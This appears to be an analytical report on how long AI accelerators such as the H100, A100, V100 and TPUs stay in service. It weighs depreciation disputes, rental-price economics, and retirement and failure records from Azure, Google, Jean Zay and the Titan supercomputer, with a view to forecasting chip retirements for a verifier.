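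Alpine Macro had three other reasons for thinking that the fears about depreciation were overstated: software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as when it was new, companies can often answer users' queries with more old chips instead of fewer new ones, and demand from China was strong. The demand from China complicates a verifier's work, because a foreign buyer might keep an old chip valuable, and so justify its owner's accounts, by taking it out of the owner's declared fleet.

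### Overstated profit without early retirement

Burry could be right that earnings are overstated even if every chip stays in service for six years. MBI Deep Dives rejects most of his argument but expresses some sympathy for a different criticism, that straight-line depreciation is the wrong pattern for accelerators. A new GPU earns the most in its first years, when companies use it to train the latest models or serve their most demanding customers. Later they move it to work that earns less. If depreciation followed that pattern, companies would record more of the GPU's cost in the early years.

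One standard way to do this is to weight the years 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. For the $300,000 server used throughout these examples, the charges would be:

| Schedule | First three years | Last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line over six years | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Front-loaded over six years | $214,000 | $86,000 |
| Straight-line over three years | $300,000 | none |

The front-loaded schedule adds $64,000 to expenses over the first three years, just over 40% of what a three-year life would add. Under this schedule, a company buying more servers each year would report noticeably lower profits but retire its machines on the same dates. An investor could therefore show that hyperscalers' earnings were too high without showing that their chips would be retired early.

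### How analysts and accountants judged the charge

Usvyatsky rejects the word "fraud". Two companies can reasonably choose different useful lives for the same chip, for example if one trains models on it continuously while the other uses it for lighter work in a cooler building. To call a company's original estimate an error, someone would have to show that it was unreasonable given what management knew at the time. Later evidence that the useful life was too long would lead only to a change in estimate.

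She thinks the better criticism is that companies did not revisit the useful lives they assumed for their servers as GPUs came to make up more of their fleets. Unlike Burry's charge, this criticism does not require showing that the companies knew six years was too long.

Usvyatsky expected companies that depreciated GPUs over six years to follow Amazon and shorten their schedules. theCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation* likewise expected hyperscalers to settle on five years. It argued that a chip would spend its first two years training models, the next two on demanding work for users and the last two on jobs that can wait. This sequence is plausible, but it is an illustration rather than a record of how chips were actually used.

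So far the forecasts have been only moderately accurate. Microsoft and CoreWeave were still using six-year schedules in mid-2026. Nebius did move to five years, but by lengthening its schedule from four.

theCUBE Research thought that changing the depreciation period by one year would not dramatically alter hyperscalers' profits. Dubach (2025), in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, estimated that shortening it from six years to three would cut Alphabet's net profit by roughly 10 percent. The two assessments are compatible because Dubach considered a much larger change. A hyperscaler could probably absorb either reduction in profit, so it would not be forced to keep defending a six-year schedule if it came to believe that its chips would retire sooner.

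No regulator appears to have publicly acted on the accusation. Dubach's commentary, updated in May 2026, mentions no action by the SEC or an auditor, and neither does the October 2026 coverage of Nvidia's claims about chip life in TechSpot and the Chinese technology site 天极网. This is weak evidence that nothing happened, because the SEC normally investigates in private and publishes its staff's questions to companies only after a review has ended. Even if the SEC decided to leave the schedules alone, that would not confirm that they predict when chips will be retired, because it might have concluded only that six years was within the range a reasonable manager could choose.

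### Burry's later writing

In January 2026 Burry debated AI spending with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and others in a written exchange titled *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* He suggested that companies could depreciate much of the equipment over "two, three, four years". On the purchases assumed above, a two-year schedule implies $293 billion of understated depreciation, and a four-year schedule implies $88 billion.

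Burry also argued that either Nvidia's chips would last five to six years and customers would need fewer of them, or they would last two to three years and the hyperscalers' earnings would collapse. By including the first outcome, he allowed that the published schedules might be about right. He had bet against Nvidia's shares and could profit in either case, so his investment position is weak evidence of when he expected chips to retire. A third possibility is that old chips stay in use while demand grows fast enough to absorb the new ones as well, and much of 2026 looked more like this.

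Burry's point about construction in progress matters more to a verifier. Equipment in this account doesn't depreciate until it enters service, and Burry suspected that companies would use the account to hide chips they had no use for. Leaving $10 billion of accelerators there for a year would avoid about $1.7 billion of depreciation. A large balance doesn't prove concealment, since chips waiting for a building or a power connection belong there. But it does mean that chips can enter service well after their purchase, so a retirement forecast should start from the day they enter service.

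Burry renewed the accusation in February 2026, this time against a group that included Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta (Mishra, 2026, *Michael Burry Warns MSFT, GOOG, META Are Using 'Sinister' Accounting*). IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Reveals 'Sinister' Accounting Tricks of Mag 7 Firms* put the possible overstatement of Oracle's earnings at up to 62 percent through 2028, more than twice the figure from three months earlier. The percentage depends on forecasts of Oracle's purchases and profits as well as on chip life, so the increase need not reflect new evidence that chips wear out or become obsolete sooner.

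After Nvidia reported its results for the quarter to April 2026, he wrote that its few large customers faced demand that was "being distorted by a training and benchmarking phase that will not last", according to the Miami Herald. This is a better objection to Nvidia's evidence than the product cycle. Kress had said in November that cloud providers were sold out. In a shortage, owners use almost any working chip, so a fully used A100 in 2025 is poor evidence of what the owner of a five-year-old H100 would do in a glut.

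### Huang's eight years

Nvidia's estimate of how long its chips last lengthened during 2026. In January its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that rental prices had risen for chips two generations old, and by May he was comparing GPUs from four or five years earlier to fine wine. On 21 October, at Nvidia's GTC conference in Berlin, he said that GPUs thought to last four years might last eight or longer, because of continual software updates and the large number of possible users (IT之家, *英伟达黄仁勋：GPU 寿命可达 8 年以上*, in Chinese).

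Most of Nvidia's large customers were already assuming that servers last five or six years, so comparing with four years overstates the change. Depreciating $100 billion of servers over eight years instead of four would halve the yearly charge, from $25 billion to $12.5 billion, while going from six years to eight would cut it by a quarter.

The claim is also hard to test. No A100 will be eight years old before 2028. 天极网's *黄仁勋认为GPU折旧周期实际更长* reports that Huang said Nvidia had designed its next generation, Vera Rubin, to last seven to eight years. Chips that entered service in late 2026 would not reach that age until 2033 or 2034. A design life also concerns how long the hardware can work, and an owner can retire a working chip before then.

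Huang was speaking partly to lenders. In the same interview he called the risk of lending against Nvidia hardware "the lowest of any asset", according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk*. That August, Nvidia had signed a memorandum with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to set up a platform that would raise more than $500 billion for computing equipment. Assuming a longer life makes the collateral look more valuable. After four years, a $300,000 server has a net book value of $100,000 on a six-year schedule and $150,000 on an eight-year one. 天极网 concludes that "eight years" was a pricing decision rather than a technical judgment. That seems a little strong, given the old TPUs, but Nvidia's estimate did lengthen just as the company began to need lenders to believe it.

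### The retirement dates each side implies

Read literally as service lives, the positions lead to very different forecasts.

| Assumed service life | Chips that entered service in 2023 retire in | Chips that entered service in 2026 retire in | Yearly retirements from a steadily replaced fleet of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years (Burry's upper figure for the product cycle) | 2026 | 2029 | 33,300 |
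| Six years (most common schedule) | 2029 | 2032 | 16,700 |
| Eight years (Huang) | 2031 | 2034 | 12,500 |

The first H100s bought in large numbers were about three years old by October 2026. If three years were their typical service life, retirements should have been well under way. Instead, CoreWeave was reporting strong demand for older generations, and Mark Zuckerberg expected Meta to keep using its GPUs after they were fully depreciated. A forecast that chips bought in 2023 would last three years would already have been wrong, although the shortage gives companies a reason to keep old chips longer than they otherwise would.

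Burry might answer that he was describing when chips lose most of their value, not when operators retire them. If so, his figure does not predict retirements, because a chip that has lost four-fifths of its earning power can stay in use for years if it still covers its running costs. Huang's figure describes how long chips can remain productive, so it may overstate how long operators keep them. An operator with a fixed power supply may replace a productive chip with a better one after four or five years.

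Both sides also argue as if all chips of a generation had the same lifetime. Suppose companies put 100,000 accelerators into service in 2024, retire 40,000 of them after four years to free up power, and keep the other 60,000 for nine years on lighter work. The average life is seven years, but no chip retires at that age. Burry could point in 2028 to 40,000 chips retired two years before their six-year schedule ended, and Nvidia could truthfully say in 2032 that eight-year-old chips were still in full use. A verifier who expected all the chips to retire in either year would be wrong, and could avoid the error only by asking owners how many chips from each year's purchases were still running.

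## H100 rental prices and the decision to keep an old chip

The price customers will pay to rent 2023 chips mostly determines whether an owner scraps them after four years or runs them for nine. H100 rental prices fell by more than 40% between 2023 and late 2025, then recovered over half of that loss in 2026.

### Rents from 2023 to late 2026

Cloud companies quote rents in dollars per GPU-hour, the price of one accelerator for one hour. The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes the longest public record in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which has two series for the H100. The first gives the range of one-year contract prices for the middle half of the market. The second combines prices across the market, with extra weight for the hyperscalers.

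| Period | One-year contract | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | none |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
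| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | none |

The midpoint of the price range for one-year H100 contracts fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or about 21 percent a year. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) attributes the fall to the growth of specialist clouds and to price cuts by hyperscalers, including a reported 44 percent cut by AWS in June 2025. Barkr called the decline structural rather than cyclical in April 2026, although one-year contract prices had already been rising for months.

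SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rebound to demand for AI agents and open models, and to higher memory prices. Memory made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned purchases, which left more work for old chips. The composite did not show the rise, probably because providers seldom change their posted prices. By February, providers had no on-demand H100s left to rent at any posted price.

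Later figures come from other sources and don't match exactly. *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (Asianet Newsable) cites data from the price tracker Ornn showing that between January and October 2026, rents rose 35 percent for the H100, 160 percent for the newer H200 and 120 percent for the newer B200. In mid-October, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported an H100 price of $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions at specialist clouds, and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised prices.

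The market weakened in November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays a report in which an executive at a company that buys computing capacity said multi-year rental prices for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November. IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%* (2026) reports that SpaceX cut its quotes for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper but tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). None of these reports gives a new price for the H100.

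### Musk's claim about old H100s

On 20 October, before prices softened, Musk told investors that H100s were "renting for more than they rented when they were new", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. His company SpaceX rents out computing power, so it benefits if investors believe this.

The indices contradict his claim for chips that were new in 2023. The October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 is near the bottom of the range for one-year contracts that year, and less than half the composite. Even the advertised median of $3.53 is below the $3.90 that SemiAnalysis gives for on-demand H100s in the second quarter of 2024.

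He is right about many H100s that entered service later. An H100 rented on a one-year contract in mid-2025 typically earned $1.80–2.10, well below the October 2026 price. SemiAnalysis also heard of H100 contracts renewed at exactly the rate agreed two or three years earlier, which comes close to his claim.

Musk argues that computing power gains value over time because better AI software gets more useful work out of each watt (IT之家, 2026). This helps explain why H100 rents held up. But better software makes new chips more valuable too, so it doesn't explain why an owner short of power would keep an H100 instead of replacing it with a newer chip.

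The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9 to 143 percent higher than a six-year straight-line decline would imply, according to Asianet Newsable. This comparison also depends on the starting price. A six-year straight line from $3.05 in early 2023 gives about $1.53 in April 2026, and the actual one-year price was 57 percent higher. A line from the composite's $6.62 in late 2023 gives about $3.90 in March 2026, but the actual composite was 28 percent lower.

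### A thin market for used chips

An owner can also sell an old chip, but the price is hard to know. Barkr, which sells valuations to lenders, valued used H100s at $25,000–30,000 and A100s at $10,000–15,000 in April 2026. In *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, written for a reseller, Harrison gives $15,000–20,000 for H100-class chips. Some of the gap may reflect the chips' condition, but there are also few public sales to compare. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) note in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that no active derivatives market provides a good reference for residual values.

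Used AI chips have few natural buyers. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that a buyer also needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, so the potential buyers are largely the same companies as the potential sellers. Barkr values an H100 more highly in a working data center with secured power than in a warehouse, and finds that eight-GPU servers sell about four times as fast as single cards.

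A resale price gives a rough minimum for how long the buyer expects to use the chip. Barkr's resale price of about $27,500 equals about 16 months of rent at the April 2026 rate of $2.40 an hour. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports an asking price of 3.4 million yuan (about $510,000) for an H100 server in China, where US export controls restrict supply. The highest monthly rent in one region was then 85,000 yuan, so a buyer who paid the asking price would need 40 months of rent to recover it, before running costs. SMM warns that a single quote is not enough to show the market level.

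Customers still rent A100s too. The price was $1.35 an hour in December 2025, according to Princeton CITP, and Ornn's data show a higher price in October 2026 than in January. The average in the Yangtze River Delta was 6.77 yuan, or about $1.00, on 9 October, after the cheapest offers had risen by 8.6 percent, according to SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026).

### Keeping a chip when there is power to spare

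An owner with spare power and space should keep a chip as long as its rent exceeds its running cost, unless a buyer offers more than the chip will earn.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself, and 1.4 kilowatts is a reasonable allowance once its share of the server, network and cooling is included. If each kilowatt costs 25 cents an hour, about 10 cents for electricity and the rest for staff, repairs and upkeep, the chip costs 35 cents an hour to run. At a rental price of $2.74 an hour, that leaves $2.39 an hour, or about $21,000 a year if the chip is always rented. It would cover its running costs if customers rented it just 13 percent of the time. At the October 2025 price of $1.70, it would still have earned $1.35 an hour after running costs.

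Princeton CITP argued in December 2025 that H100 and A100 rents had collapsed to operating costs plus a small margin. An H100 renting for $2.10 an hour would then have to cost close to $2 an hour to run, or more than $1.40 per kilowatt-hour, many times the normal price of electricity. The claim is more plausible if operating costs include loan repayments, but the owner owes those whether or not the chip is running.

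### Keeping a chip when power is limited

If a new chip can only go in where an old one comes out, the owner should compare what each earns from the same power. The old chip is worth keeping while

(rent − running cost) ÷ kilowatts, for the old chip

is greater than

(average rent − running cost − capital cost) ÷ kilowatts, for the new one.

The comparison leaves out the old chip's capital cost because its owner has already paid for it. If floor space is the limit, the owner can make the same comparison per rack.

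Most of these figures exist for Nvidia's GB300, a recent Blackwell chip. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of them, or 2.08 kilowatts each. Nishball and colleagues put the rent at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 an hour on a six-year fixed-price contract. The six-year price is the right one to use because the GB300 will age too. The two prices are consistent, since a rent that starts at $6.75 and falls by 21 percent a year averages just over $4.00 over six years.

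The purchase price can be estimated in two ways:

- Nvidia has promised some specialist clouds that it will rent their chips itself, at set prices, if they can't find better customers. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, these prices average $2.36 an hour over six years, at which the owner roughly breaks even. That is $124,000 in total, or about $97,000 after running costs.
- Jensen Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $50 billion, according to 赵, in *黄仁勋回应焦点*. This comes to $104,000 per GB300, but includes the building.

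Spreading $100,000 over six years at 10 percent interest, about the rate CoreWeave pays on unsecured bonds, gives a capital cost of $2.62 an hour.

For 2025, the newer chip is the B200. Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investment newsletter, puts its price at $40,000 late that year, so $50,000 is plausible once a share of the server and network is included. SemiAnalysis gives a composite rent of $3.68 in April 2026, which is probably too high for 2025. With the same yearly decline, that rent averages $2.21 over six years. The table assumes a B200 draws 2 kilowatts.

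| Dollars per hour | H100, October 2025 | B200, late 2025 | H100, October 2026 | GB300, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1.70 | 2.21 | 2.74 | 4.00 |
| Running cost | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Capital cost | none | 1.31 | none | 2.62 |
| Net income | 1.35 | 0.40 | 2.39 | 0.86 |
| Net income per kilowatt | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.71 | 0.41 |

Keeping the H100 was the better choice by a wide margin in both years. An owner who considered only the GB300's first-year rent of $6.75 would have found the two chips almost equal in 2026, with the GB300 at $1.74 per kilowatt.

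On one-year contracts, a Blackwell GB300 brings in about $3.25 per kilowatt each hour, 1.7 times the H100's $1.96. That gap is much smaller than the difference in efficiency on an index cited by Princeton CITP, which rated Blackwell chips about 25 times as efficient. Princeton CITP had expected Blackwell to make H100s uneconomical in power-limited data centers at any rental price.

### How far the retirement date moves

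Now suppose that from each starting price, H100 rents go back to falling by 21 percent a year, and that the newer chip's net income per kilowatt stays the same. The owner should retire the H100 at these dates:

| | At 2025 prices | At 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Power to spare | Mid-2032 | Mid-2035 |
| Power limited | End of 2029 | Mid-2031 |

H100 rents were 61 percent higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, which made the estimated retirement date three years later for an owner with spare power. Rents would take two years to fall back to their earlier level at the assumed rate of decline, and the decline also starts a year later. The three-year shift is the same whatever running cost is assumed. For an owner with limited power, the date moved by only about 18 months, because new chips had also become more profitable. Microsoft and CoreWeave did not change their six-year depreciation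 schedules.

The dates are much less certain than the shift. H100s installed in 2023 would be 12 years old in 2035, and many would probably have failed by then. A better chip could also lead owners to replace them sooner. If Nvidia's next generation earned $1.00 per kilowatt each hour after capital costs, an owner with limited power should replace its H100s in late 2028. At 2025 rents, it should replace them immediately.

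### Power shortages can work in either direction

A power shortage brings retirement forward most strongly when the owner has already bought the new chips, because their cost is then sunk, like that of the H100s. A GB300 in storage could earn $3.00 per kilowatt each hour in its first year, compared with $1.71 for the H100 using the power now, so the owner should swap them at once unless the new chips could be resold for about what they cost. Such a resale may have been possible in 2026, when the data firm Silicon Data estimated that a B200 was worth 158 percent of its original cost, according to Playtech's *Plăcile video NVIDIA ar putea rezista peste 8 ani* (2026). A verifier could therefore treat a growing stock of declared chips in storage as a warning of early retirements elsewhere in the fleet.

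A shortage can also delay retirement, because an H100 that already has a power connection can earn money while new chips wait for theirs. Barkr reports that about half of the data centers planned for 2026 were behind schedule because they lacked grid capacity or equipment. Replacing the H100s also takes time, and Huang said that new systems typically need four to six months from shipment to operation. If the space sat unused for two of those months, the owner would lose about $2,500 of H100 income per kilowatt, equal to 12 percent of the GB300's net income over six years.

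Some owners were limited more by chip supply or financing than by power. Nishball and colleagues thought that chip production had become the main constraint by early 2026, and that financing was one of the biggest obstacles by the middle of the year. An owner that has power but can't get new chips, or can't borrow to buy them, should keep its H100s longer, just as an owner with spare power should.

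Falling rents don't necessarily mean earlier retirement. If six-year rents for the GB300 dropped by 30 percent, to $2.80, the chip would no longer cover its capital cost, and nobody would buy one to replace a working H100. If H100 rents also fell by 30 percent and then declined as before, they would stay above the running cost until about 2034. But in a glut many chips would have no customer, and owners that had already bought newer chips would rent those out before their H100s.

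### Why book value should not count, and how it can

Neither rule uses net book value. A three-year-old server that cost $300,000 has a net book value of $150,000 on a six-year schedule and $75,000 on a four-year one. In both cases it earns about $167,000 a year above its running cost at October 2026 rents, which the owner gives up by retiring it. Once the rent falls below the running cost, keeping the server to avoid a write-off adds to the loss. Mark Zuckerberg expects Meta to keep using fully depreciated GPUs, which fits this reasoning.

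Reported profit can still influence the decision. Retiring the server early means an immediate charge, so a manager whose bonus depends on profit might wait. After six years, the manager still has an incentive to keep it, because the depreciation expense of 71 cents an hour per chip has ended and the same rent produces a higher reported profit.

Tax law sets its own depreciation schedule, so the amount not yet deducted for tax can differ from net book value. If the owner had $10,000 per chip left to deduct and the tax rate was 21 percent, scrapping the chip would bring forward a tax saving of $2,100. That is about five weeks of the H100's net income in October 2026, and the owner would have received most of the saving later if they had kept the chip. Taxes should therefore matter only when the choice between keeping and scrapping the chip is already close.

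Loan terms can matter more. Nishball and colleagues report that lenders want a project's cash income to be at least 1.3 times its debt payments, and typically lend 70 to 80 percent of the hardware's value. Suppose a loan requires a company to maintain that ratio, and the company has $135 million in annual cash income and $100 million in annual debt payments. If its old H100s contribute $10 million of that income, switching them off during a long refit would lower the ratio to 1.25 and violate the loan terms, even if the replacement chips would earn more later. A residual-value guarantee could also lead an owner to keep a chip until the guarantee date.

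## Accelerators whose retirement is on record

At recent rents, an owner should keep an H100 for many years, but the chip is too new for anyone to know whether owners will. Older accelerators provide better evidence. Microsoft has withdrawn several generations of GPUs from its Azure cloud, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee recorded when the GPUs in one of its supercomputers failed.

### GPUs that Azure withdrew

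Azure rents out GPUs in named series of virtual machines, each with one GPU model. Before Microsoft withdraws a series, it publishes a date after which it will stop any virtual machines still running. Microsoft set that date at 6 September 2023 for the K80 (*Migrate your NC and NC_Promo series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*), the P100 (*Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*) and the P40 (*Migrate your ND series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*). For the V100, it set a date of 30 September 2025.

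These notices don't say when Azure first offered each chip. For the M60, a chip meant more for graphics than for AI, Nutanix's *Azure NV Series EOL Announcement* (2023) gives both dates. For the others, the table starts from the month Nvidia announced the chip, so the last column is an upper limit.

| Chip | Earliest possible start | Withdrawn from Azure | Longest possible service |
|---|---|---|---|
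| K80 | November 2014 (announced) | 6 September 2023 | 8.8 years |
| P100 | April 2016 (announced) | 6 September 2023 | 7.4 years |
| P40 | September 2016 (announced) | 6 September 2023 | 7.0 years |
| M60 | December 2016 (first offered on Azure) | 31 August 2023 | 6.7 years |
| V100 | May 2017 (announced) | 30 September 2025, later in eight regions | 8.4 years |

Microsoft assumed a useful life of three years for its servers until July 2020, when it raised the figure to four years. It raised it again, to six years, in July 2022. The first M60 servers were therefore fully depreciated by the end of November 2019, but customers could rent them for another three years and nine months.

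Servers added later in a series were in service for less time. If Microsoft installed its M60s evenly over two years, their average age at withdrawal was 5.7 years and the youngest were 4.7 years old. All of them would have outlasted the three-year life that Microsoft assumed when it bought them.

The answer for the V100 depends on which depreciation schedule we use, because Microsoft lengthened the useful life of servers it already owned. The next table shows what would have happened to V100 servers if they had entered service on 1 January of each year and left on 30 September 2025.

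| Entered service | Age at withdrawal | Compared with the schedule at purchase | Compared with the final schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7.75 years | 4.75 years late | 3.75 years late |
| 2019 | 6.75 years | 3.75 years late | 9 months late |
| 2020 | 5.75 years | 2.75 years late | 3 months early |
| 2021 | 4.75 years | 9 months late | 15 months early |

A verifier who relied on the schedule at purchase would have predicted too early a retirement for every one of these servers, in most cases by about three years or more. Assuming six years for every server would have been off by less than two years in each row. Azure's record fits Microsoft's current schedule fairly well, even though Microsoft used a much shorter one when it bought most of these chips.

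The announced withdrawal dates were better forecasts than the depreciation schedules, but they changed too. In August 2021 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the K80 series a year later. Microsoft's *NC-series Azure Virtual Machines retirement extended to 31 August 2023* (2022) added a year in response to customer feedback, and the final date was 6 September 2023. Microsoft also gave the P100 and P40 an extra year, and extended the V100 in eight regions to dates between February and June 2026. Microsoft's documentation for Chinese customers gives June 2027 instead of June 2026 for one of these regions, China North 3. Each of these changes kept the chips on offer for longer, so a verifier should treat the first announced date as the earliest likely withdrawal date.

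Age alone doesn't explain the retirement dates. Microsoft withdrew the K80 and the newer P40 on the same day, although Nvidia had announced them 22 months apart. It withdrew the V100 but kept the T4, a slower chip released about a year later, which it recommended to customers for running AI models on work that could wait. Microsoft may have kept the T4 because it draws far less power than the V100. An operator that withdraws several chip models at once will retire its chips in large batches, even if it bought them gradually.

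The notices cover the withdrawal of a product, and Microsoft could have kept using the chips itself or sold them. It described the K80 withdrawal as part of its plan to "retire aging hardware", so many of the machines probably left service soon afterwards. But the notices don't give the number of chips or the date they were unplugged.

These chips also predate the AI boom. Microsoft had invested less in them than in its H100s, and the K80 and P100 were due for replacement when far fewer companies were competing for accelerators. Azure's dates come from only one operator, and AWS and Google Cloud, which rented out some of the same models, may have kept them for longer or shorter periods.

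### Chips that AWS and Google have kept

The chief executive of AWS claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, according to the software engineer Goedecke in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. If that is true, the equipment Amazon retired ahead of schedule in 2024 included no A100 servers.

Nvidia announced the A100 in May 2020, so the oldest of these servers could have been almost six years old. Amazon assumed a four-year life for servers when it bought the first ones. Any that it installed before 2021 and later moved back to a five-year schedule were fully depreciated by the time of the claim. Like Nvidia's statement that old A100s were still fully used, the claim comes from a company that benefits if investors believe chips last. But it is more informative than Nvidia's because it covers every A100 server AWS had bought, including any it might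 have scrapped. Individual chips could still have failed, and Goedecke points out that AWS might have a stock of unused A100s to replace them.

Google's old TPUs, which came up in the dispute over depreciation, have run for longer. Amin Vahdat, who oversees AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, said at an Andreessen Horowitz event in October 2025, "Our 7- and 8-year-old TPUs have 100 percent utilization" (transcript published as *Surviving the AI Sprint*). The ages are consistent with Google's own history of its chips, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which dates the second-generation TPU to 2017 and the third to 2018.

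Google deployed the first TPU v2 machines in May 2017, when Alphabet depreciated servers over three years. They were fully depreciated by May 2020, more than five years before Vahdat spoke, and could have kept running all that time. A TPU v3 installed in October 2018 would have had its schedule extended by a year in 2021 and would have been fully depreciated in October 2022, three years before his remark.

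Vahdat explained that customers prefer the latest generation but "they'll take whatever they can get". He also said that Google was short of power, which makes it harder to explain why it kept these chips running. According to figures from Jouppi and colleagues, Ironwood, the 2025 generation, has about 29 times the peak performance per watt of TPU v2. Switching off 123 TPU v2 supercomputers, about 31,500 chips in total, would free enough power for one Ironwood supercomputer with 29 times their combined peak performance. Under the rule for owners with limited power, Google should have made that swap unless it couldn't get the new chips or would have had to rebuild the data center first. It is plausible that Google would have had to rebuild, because TPU v2 is air-cooled and Ironwood is liquid-cooled.

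Vahdat didn't say how many of the old TPUs were left. He said he expected that when Google moves its largest training runs to newer chips at other sites, people will run other jobs on the chips left behind. A verifier should therefore not take the end of large training runs at a site as a sign that its chips are about to be retired.

### Ten years on Jean Zay

The operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, plan a similar move to lighter work. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that the supercomputer's GPUs do intensive computing for five to six years and are busy 85 to 94 percent of that time. The operators then reuse them in less demanding configurations for several more years.

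The study spreads the carbon emissions from making the computers over ten years, with six years of intensive use and four of lighter use. A longer assumed lifetime makes the results look better, even though profit is not involved. Using six years instead of ten would raise the yearly emissions from manufacturing the computing equipment from 75 tonnes to 125, and the total footprint of the machine's H100 section by about 12 percent.

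The figure of five to six years of intensive use reflects the operators' actual practice. The ten-year total is a forecast for the 1,456 H100s they installed in 2024. On that plan, the operators would stop using the chips intensively in 2030 and retire them in 2034.

Jean Zay may be a better guide than a hyperscaler to how a government will treat its own accelerators. A public laboratory doesn't need to earn more from a chip than a rival could, and it has to wait for funding to replace it. If a party declared such a machine and the verifier assumed a six-year life, the verifier could forecast the retirement of every chip in the machine four years too early.

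### Titan's 18,688 GPUs

The most detailed public record of GPUs wearing out comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge ran from 2012 until the summer of 2019. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one in each computing node. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes more than 100,000 years of combined GPU service. The data include each GPU's serial number, its position in the machine and how long it ran before it failed or was removed, which is close to what a verifier would want from a chip declaration.

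Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Titan had about one GPU failure a week in its early years, instead of the one a day that had been forecast. Failures began to rise in July 2015. In the first two months of 2016, GPU memory errors stopped 47 computing jobs, compared with 58 in all of 2015. At the peak, after about three and a half years in service, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day.

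By late 2016 investigators had found a manufacturing fault on the circuit board that carries the GPU, though the chip itself was sound. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a summary of the research, attributes the failures to silver sulfide corrosion of a resistor. The laboratory couldn't easily repair the part, so it had to replace the whole unit. Because Nvidia no longer made the K20X, Oak Ridge could replace only some of the GPUs. Nvidia predicted which ones would fail next from their age, position and heat exposure, using a model that was more than 90 percent accurate at its peak. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500 GPUs, about half of those in the machine, using some newly manufactured units.

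The table gives these failures as yearly rates to show how much they changed. The last two rows use the round numbers Zimmer and colleagues gave when comparing the two halves of the machine after the replacements.

| GPUs | Failures | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 18,688, early years | One a week | 0.3 percent |
| All 18,688, at the peak | 12 a day | 23 percent |
| 9,500 replacements | One a day | 4 percent |
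| 9,188 older GPUs | Five a day | 20 percent |

These rates overstate how many GPUs were permanently lost, because a healthy GPU can have an occasional memory error. Oak Ridge usually removed a GPU only after several errors.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counts failures among the 19,319 GPUs first installed in the Titan supercomputer before 2016. Of those GPUs, 3,093 had a memory error that the hardware could detect but not correct, and 1,127 lost their connection to the rest of the computer. The other 15,099, or 78 percent, had neither failure on record by the time they left Titan or the data ended.

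The laboratory removed many GPUs before they could fail, so that 78 percent is not a seven-year survival rate. It had replaced 9,500 GPUs by July 2017, and at most 4,220 of them were among the recorded failures. The other 5,000 or more were probably still working when they were replaced. Preventive replacement may therefore have removed more GPUs than failure did.

Statisticians deal with such early removals by counting a GPU as a survivor until the day it leaves and ignoring it afterwards. If 10,000 GPUs reach a given age and 100 fail in the next month, the estimated share surviving falls by 1 percent. GPUs removed while still healthy reduce the 10,000 but don't count as failures. This works well if the healthy GPUs that leave are typical of the rest. At Oak Ridge they were the ones most likely to fail soon, so the method would make the fleet look more durable than it was unless the researchers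 corrected for this. Goedecke says that Ostrouchov and colleagues tried to correct for it.

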